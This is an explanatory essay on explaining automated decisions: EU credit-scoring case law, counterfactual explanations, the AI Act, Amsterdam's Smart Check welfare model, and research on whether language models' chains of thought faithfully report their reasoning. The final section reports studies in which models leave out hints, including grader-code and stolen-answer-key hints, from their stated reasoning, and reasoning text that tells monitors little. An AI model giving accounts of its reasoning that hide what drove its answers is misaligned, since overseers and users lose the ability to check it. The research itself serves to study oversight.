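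CK meets this test more easily because the operator refused her and told her that her credit rating was the reason. It is harder for someone when an online shop doesn't offer them the option of paying by instalments. In Germany, the higher regional court in Nuremberg required the person to prove that an unlawful automated decision had taken place (OLG Nürnberg, *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025*, 2025). The court did not expect the credit agency to help with the proof, since the agency can't see how its customers decide either. People may therefore have to find out a good deal about a decision before they can ask for an explanation.

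According to a case summary on Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Bavarian legal database, a court in Bayreuth decided that a credit agency has to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight. The court also accepted that a person can claim damages for feeling powerless when automated processing isn't transparent enough.

### Counterfactual explanations

The Court of Justice's suggestion about changes in the data resembles a method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued shortly before that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, and they presented this method as something companies could offer anyway. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss legal centre CDBF, links the Court's suggestion to this method, which it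 considers a good one.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses a loan to a person whose income is £30,000, but would have granted it if his income had been £45,000. The bank can give this explanation without revealing its model or understanding how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues hoped that such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

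There are usually many changes that would have led to approval, so they look for the smallest. In symbols, the software looks for the altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the real application, f is the model's output and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term is large if the altered application doesn't get that output. The second, d, is the distance between the altered application and the real one. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the first term counts, and the software raises it until the altered application gets the wanted output or one close enough to it.

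To measure distance, one has to add up things as different as years and percentages. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k, and MAD is the median absolute deviation. Suppose five people have had credit for 3, 5, 8, 11 and 20 years. The median is 8, and their distances from it are 5, 3, 0, 3 and 12 years. The median of these distances is 3, so the MAD is three years. An unusually long history, such as the 20 years here, hardly affects the MAD. Adding up the changes in this way also favours explanations that change only a few features, and these are easier to read.

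### The loan applicant's two ways to pass

The bank applicant scored 600, below the 650 needed for a loan, because she used 80% of her card limit and had only two years of credit history. Suppose the model counts card use above 50% of the limit as high and a credit history under five years as short. The MAD is 15 percentage points for card use and three years for credit history.

| Change | New score | Distance |
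|---|---|---|
| Card use from 80% to 50% | 680 | 30/15 = 2 |
| Credit history from 2 to 5 years | 660 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Both | 700 | 3 |

The model's output is 1 if the bank approves her and 0 if it refuses. If λ is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for the unchanged application, which is lower than its value for either change, so the software doesn't yet have an explanation. If λ is 10, the formula gives 10 for the unchanged application, 1 for the longer history and 2 for the lower card use. The software selects the longer history because it has the lowest value, and the bank tells her, "If you had had credit for five years, you would have got the loan."

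Unlike a ranking of reasons, this shows her that one change is enough, but that change is the slower of the two. The formula selected the history because three years is a typical difference between applicants, and it does not account for how long a change takes or whether the applicant can make it.

### Actionability

An explanation is *actionable* to the extent that the person can use it to change the outcome. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, counts this and ease of understanding among the most important qualities of an explanation for the person a decision is about. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), by Ustun, Spangher and Liu, proposes a method that searches only for changes a person can make. The developer marks features such as age as fixed, limits others to a realistic direction or range, and scores how difficult each change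 would be. For the loan applicant, such a method would rule out a longer history this year and select lower card use. It can also show that some applicants have no way to get approved, which a bank and its regulator would want to know before the bank uses the model.

Actionable explanations are less useful for contesting a decision. The expert in CK's case mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind a factor. Suppose a woman is refused a phone contract only because of her sex. She can't act on the explanation "You would have passed if you were a man", but she needs it to complain about discrimination. A method that searches only for changes she can make would leave it out and might suggest a change of address instead.

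Wachter and colleagues recognised this use. They tried their method on a model that predicted law students' grades from race and earlier test results. Some of the counterfactuals changed the student's race, which showed that the model used race in its predictions. They also recommended giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one.

Providing several counterfactuals helps, but somebody still has to choose which ones. With 20 features, the bank could change any one alone or any of 190 pairs, and most features can change by different amounts. The bank that Martens and colleagues imagined, which gave a woman three true reasons and left out her sex, could have met a requirement to provide several counterfactuals. A rule requiring companies to include any change to a protected characteristic that would have altered the result would be harder to evade, though a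 company could still use an innocent-looking feature that correlates with that characteristic.

### Assumptions about the applicant's life

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that counterfactuals and the American lists of principal reasons both depend on assumptions that people easily overlook.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Lower your card use to 50%" doesn't specify an action, since the applicant could pay off debt or open a second card, which would raise her total limit. If the bank measures the length of her credit history by the average age of her accounts, the second card would also shorten it. Counterfactuals usually hold all the other features constant, but in practice features often change together.

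They also question the assumption that the training data are enough to put features on a common scale. The loan example had this problem, because the MAD made a three-year wait count as half as large a change as paying down a card. Even a better estimate of how hard a change is would be an average, and a change that is easy for one applicant can be impossible for another.

The bank's model also leaves out how paying down her card would affect the rest of the applicant's life. If she uses money she had put aside for rent, she may get the loan and lose her flat. But paying off expensive debt may be worth doing even if she never applies again.

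The last group of assumptions is about the model. It has to stay the same, but a bank may retrain it while the applicant is saving money. It has to be monotonic, so that she can't lose points by paying off more than the bank suggested. And the outcome has to be yes or no, but a bank may offer her a high interest rate at 660 points and a lower one at 680.

Companies could address some of these problems. A bank could, for example, promise to honour its explanation for six months even if it changes the model. But Barocas and colleagues point out that the remedies have drawbacks. To recommend a change that suits the applicant, the bank would have to know more about her health, family and savings, so an explanation meant to respect her autonomy could require her to give up more of her privacy. If the bank chooses for her instead, it gains power over what she does. And the more counterfactuals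 it discloses, the easier it becomes to reconstruct the model, which again raises the problem of trade secrets.

Dun & Bradstreet calculated CK's score, but the phone operator decided what to do with it, so a counterfactual about the contract needs the operator's cut-off. Without it, the agency can tell CK how many points she would have gained with a different address, but not whether she would have got the contract. If the operator refused her automatically, she could try asking it for an explanation under Article 15 too, but that would be harder if an employee made the final decision.

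### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, a newer law, covers some decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision about her that is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She must ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system to make the decision. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

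Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in areas such as employment, education, migration and credit scoring. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably matter most in cases that the GDPR does not cover, such as when a loan officer sees a score and then decides for herself.

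In CK's case, Article 86 would require the explanation to come from the phone operator, which at least knows its own cut-off. But the article may not cover her, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, and a fixed formula that gives a few facts equal weight may not do that. Even if it does cover her, the operator might not have to say much. Krutský and colleagues note that experts dispute whether the Act requires methods such as feature attribution or counterfactuals. A deployer might argue that "we use a credit score, and yours was below our minimum" describes the role of the system and the main element of the decision. That would be too little under the Court of Justice's reading of "meaningful information" in the GDPR, and CDBF's commentary suggests that the judgment could also guide the interpretation of Article 86.

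It is also uncertain when the right takes effect in practice. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU adopted amendments called the AI Omnibus, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the obligations for such systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), warns against assuming that the Omnibus postponed everything and advises companies to check the date for each obligation.

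One can therefore read the law in two ways, and a court may have to decide between them. Someone refused a loan today could argue that Article 86 already applies and refers directly to the list in Annex III, so the bank owes her an explanation now. The bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so it owes her no explanation until December 2027. Her reading fits the wording of the postponement better, but the bank's fits its purpose, since companies would otherwise have to explain systems before they had to keep the documentation that the Act requires.

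SRD Rechtsanwälte explain that systems already in use before the new date generally have to meet the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If this exemption extends to Article 86, a bank could keep using an old scoring model and have no duty under the AI Act to explain it.

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22, under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal was separate from the AI Omnibus and did not become law with it. The new wording would make automatic refusals easier for a phone operator to justify, but it would keep customers' rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, on which the Court of Justice based the right to an explanation.

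## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: explanation to the public

The city of Amsterdam gave journalists the code and documents for Smart Check, a scoring model, while the city was still developing it. The model was meant to select welfare applications for investigation. CK, by contrast, spent years in court trying to learn how a company had scored her. MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports describe the Amsterdam project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

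Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Over six years, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefits fraud. It had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. The whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### One flagged application

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Applicants' payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. He said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

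Officials wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection of which applications to investigate, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find more of the applications with serious mistakes. They estimated that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since people who receive too much may have to repay it.

The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and whether she had received benefits before. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

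Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which gives each feature its own readable curve, over alternatives that Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes as more opaque. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to investigators. Suppose an applicant's baseline is 0, and she gets +0.30 for having three addresses on file, +0.15 for her savings and −0.10 for her history of benefits (all invented numbers). Her total of 0.35 converts to a risk score of 0.59, so the model flags her. Without the points for her addresses, her score would be 0.51. An official can therefore truthfully tell her that the addresses put her over the threshold, and she can point out if one of them is a clerical error.

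In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), the city promises this kind of explanation for every flag. Staff were the main recipients, and the city trained them to use the information without trusting it too much. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

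### Advice from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff explained the model's purpose, data and features to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, however, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

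Openresearch.amsterdam, which carries the city's account of the project, lists three objections from the council. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities (in its letter, it put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%). It also objected more broadly to the city using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control.

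The city dropped age and several other features but went ahead. The council could object to the use of year of birth because the city had told it what the model used, so in this respect the explanation worked. But the council had wanted to stop the project, and instead it helped improve the model. Its complaint about democratic control also had some basis. The elected city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing councillors rather than asking them.

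### A bias that no single explanation contained

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The model's 15 features did not include nationality or gender, so no explanation of a single flag could have mentioned them. A wrongly flagged migrant would have read accurate figures about her addresses and savings. The city found the bias by comparing groups, which required the nationality data it had kept out of the model.

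The comparison also depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports gives figures for the original model, which work out as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But by the measure in the third row, it was unfair to Dutch applicants, since a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because the groups differed in how many applicants had something to investigate, which the figures imply was about 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch. When groups differ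 like this, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

Even those percentages depend on the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating was partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations would pick up past prejudices.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose 60 of every 100 non-Western people in the data needed investigating, but only 40 of every 100 Western people did. If the software counts each of the 60 as 0.83 of a person and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups contribute 50. It swaps these weights for people who didn't need investigating, which removes the link between nationality and needing investigation from the data.

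The reweighting largely worked. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. The curves were still readable, but part of their shape now came from the new weights, and nobody could tell which part by looking at them.

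The developers also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model between spring and August 2023, this time with real consequences. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

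Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications. The journalists' account is more detailed and includes a likely cause. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

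The reversed bias was harder to explain, and "inconclusive" may be a fair description of it. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The women's rate would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. An official can explain a single flag on the day the model makes it, but the city can't find out whether the model treats women worse than men until the model has wrongly flagged many people.

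Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with an enormous bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

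### What outsiders could check

Three years earlier, The Hague District Court (2020) had ruled on SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch government system that combined records from tax, benefits and other agencies to identify people at higher risk of fraud. Civil society groups had sued the State, which told the court that SyRI only compared existing records using a simple decision tree. The court could not verify this because the State kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that people would not adapt their behaviour to them.

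The State did explain that each indicator carried points and that a case needed enough points to pass a cut-off. SyRI may therefore have been almost as simple as the bank's points card, and a black box mainly because it was secret, as Rudin argued of COMPAS. But the government did not have to tell people that SyRI had reported them as a risk, and the court found it hard to see how they could defend themselves. The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system linked fraud to poverty or a migrant background, though it did not find that SyRI discriminated. The court found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" for anyone to check whether the safeguards were good enough, and struck it down as a breach of the right to private life. The State did not appeal, according to the campaign group Privacy First.

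Rotterdam's model was less secret but much harder to understand. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank people already on welfare, and each year investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and combined 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model after nearly two years of requests, and published an investigation with the magazine WIRED in 2023. Rotterdam had refused to release the training data, but had accidentally left it in the source code of a file of charts.

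The journalists tested the model without having to read its 500 trees. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model, in effect calculating a counterfactual for every person in the file. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a score in the high-risk range. When the journalists did the same with Dutch language skills, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to get such a score as people with good Dutch. Age was the most important input, and younger people scored higher, although the training data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

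But the journalists did not know the results of the investigations, so they could show that Rotterdam's model flagged women more often, but not that it wrongly flagged them more often. Their experiment would also have missed the bias in Smart Check. Changing an applicant's nationality would not have altered her score, because nationality was not an input.

European data protection law barred Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the journalists confirmed the bias that the city had reported and found another, against parents, that it had missed.

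### Whether to score applicants at all

By the end of the pilot, officials, welfare recipients and journalists knew an unusual amount about Smart Check but still disagreed about whether it should exist.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whose own bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. This is a strong argument against treating the old process as a safe default, but it would be stronger if the model had clearly done better in the pilot. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not impressed by the comparison, because the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory.

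Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks no correction would have been enough. A model that is fair to migrants and to women may still be unfair to migrant women, and there are always smaller groups to check. He also doubts that a government should use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do, and being able to read Smart Check's curves doesn't settle whether it should.

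*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the advice of an independent committee that the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit convened to consider Rotterdam's model. The committee would allow cities to profile welfare recipients under strict conditions, including that officials can explain the selection. It judged Rotterdam's method too complex to meet that condition. It accepted age as a criterion but rejected postcode, gender and number of children. Amsterdam's Participation Council, however, had called the use of age discriminatory. Both groups knew they were discussing age, so more transparency would not have narrowed their disagreement.

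The committee also thought more profiling is acceptable if the city uses it to help people rather than catch them. De Zwart asks why Amsterdam doesn't build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, perhaps more often for some groups than others, but someone it wrongly selected might only get a letter offering money she can't claim, instead of a visit from an investigator.

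## A language model's account of its own reasoning

Anyone who wants to know why a chatbot gave an answer can ask it. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

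The researchers also traced the model's internal activity and found a different method, which did not involve carrying a 1. One path estimated the size of the sum by adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 to get something near 92. Another path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model's reply is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 makes 95. It is also a plausible account of how the model got that answer, but not a faithful one.

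### Where the textbook answer comes from

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text, most of it written by people. When people explain how they added two numbers, they usually describe the method they learned at school, so a model trained on such text will describe that method too.

The model learned to add in another way. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, whatever internal procedure produced them. Nobody designed the two paths, and the model had no description of them to imitate. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a model learns to do a calculation and to explain it through different processes, so it can have a skill without any insight into how the skill works.

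Jacovi and Goldberg warned about text generators that imitate human reasons for another model's decisions. When a language model explains its own decision, the same network produces both the decision and the reasons, so readers can easily assume that the reasons come from knowledge of how it made the decision. The sum is only one example, and the tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can't show how often a model's explanations are wrong.

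### Reasons written before the answer

Claude wrote its explanation of the sum after the answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. Many models now also write out their working before they answer, in text called a *chain of thought*. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought.

A chain of thought can be part of the model's calculation. Language models write one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out at once. But each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add those two numbers.

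Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering it. Suppose they change the 340 to 350 and let the model continue. If it answers 418, it used the altered number. If it still answers 408, it either worked out the answer some other way or corrected the mistake without saying so.

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models, cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. How much the answers depended on the text varied a lot from task to task, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that the models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. A chain of thought may therefore be real working or text that leads up to an answer the model would have given anyway.

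### The hint test

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out an important reason by supplying a reason themselves. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the professor's opinion probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

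The test counts only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose text acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a model switches on 40 questions out of 100, and its text acknowledges the hint in 10 of those, the rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models cues, such as an authority's opinion or example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought contained other reasons for those answers and did not mention the cues.

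Reasoning models might have done better, since they rely more on what they write. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six types of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
- a visual pattern pointing to an option
- an answer hidden in the question's metadata
- the code of a program that would grade the answer
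- an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation.

According to Young, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation may still omit the real reason. Training the models with rewards for correct answers raised the rates only modestly, and the improvement soon levelled off.

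*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions, which don't normally contain planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, and support each answer with different reasoning. At least one of those explanations must then be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

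### What changes the rate

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The hint always pointed to a wrong answer. In about a third of the runs with a written hint, the model switched to that answer, which gave 10,276 cases to examine. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

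| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers whose text acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

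The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position, changed very few answers. The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to an expert or to their own consistency. Chatbot users rarely supply a stolen answer key, but they often mention what they or somebody else already thinks. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

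The models' overall rates of acknowledging hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Even within his study, the rate across all models was 69.7% with one judge but 82.6% with a second method that looked for keywords first. A percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers worded the hints and judged the responses.

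Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words related to the hint, such as "professor". These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

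### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. A network's calculation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so every chain of thought must leave something out.

They ran the test on three small models, and it rated at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. When they replaced those chains with three dots, more than a fifth of the answers changed in many of their settings, so the text had mattered even though it did not mention the hint. They also found that the text could carry part of the hint's influence without naming it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write down facts that favour D, which might then lead it to answer D. A reader would see facts that contributed to the answer but not why the model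 had picked them.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that the explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because an unfaithful model would keep leaving the hint out. That inference seems too generous, because a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of doing so at least once in 16. A user normally reads one attempt, which in this example would leave out the professor 87% of the time.

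Miller's work on contrastive questions also suggests that this omission is more serious than most. If someone asks why the model answered D instead of B, the reason is the professor's opinion, because nothing else differed between the two runs. A chain of thought that leaves it out is incomplete in the same way as the bank's letter that did not mention the applicant's sex.

### When the model needs the text

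A stronger reply to the hint test is that a hint such as "the answer is D" is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down. A harder problem may need more steps than the model's layers can handle at once. The model then has to write some of them down to get the answer, and a person can read those steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in the title of a 2025 post that chains of thought "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026).

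The argument depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could do some two-step reasoning internally. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identified Texas and then Austin, without writing "Texas". When they replaced the internal activity for Texas with that for California, it answered Sacramento. The more steps a model can do internally, the fewer problems will require it to write its reasoning down.

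Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text shows only the steps it had to write. A model planning a long car repair has to list the parts in some order, but it can leave out its preference for one manufacturer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning text of its GPT-6 Astra model was less informative to monitors than its predecessor's.

### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

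*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hint tests will become less useful as models get better at ignoring hints. It proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and says his age was important. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answer for a similar but younger patient.

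They tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from data on health, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects. The observers were five other language models. Each saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

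gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

A convincing explanation might help observers even if it came from somebody who knew nothing about the model's inner workings. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, but not by much. For the GPT-5 models, which showed the largest difference of any family, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. A model's own explanation does seem to contain some information about the model that a substitute lacks, but most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

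Some explanations made the predictions worse. Between about 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle.

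People may benefit less than other models do from a language model's explanations of its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants saw its answer to one question and guessed its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

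That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and some of the improvement may have come from participants seeing the questions a second time. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. Some other details misled people into changing correct predictions to wrong ones. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

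Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the models' accuracy by an average of about 15 and 30 percentage points. On the questions people had answered, a model's predictions matched the people's predictions only about 60% of the time. The larger gains in Mayne and colleagues' study are therefore weak evidence that explanations help human users. Hong and Roth found no clear advantage for chains of thought over explanations written after the answer either, at least when language models made the predictions.

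### Asking a model to notice its own activity

A model's own explanations have only a small advantage, which raises the question of whether it can observe its internal activity at all. Conversation can't settle this, because the model was trained on people's descriptions of their thoughts and can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in 2025 in which researchers put a concept into the model's internal activity, so they knew the correct answer in advance.

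The researchers found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activity when they asked it to talk about dust, then subtracting its average activity for other words. They added this pattern to the model's activity in a separate conversation, where they told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes trials in which the model first writes about the concept and then infers from its own text that something made it do so.

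Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the researchers used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. To check whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes, the researchers added them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. It did not say yes more often. In another control, they told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept without claiming to have noticed anything. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model in advance that half the trials are controls.

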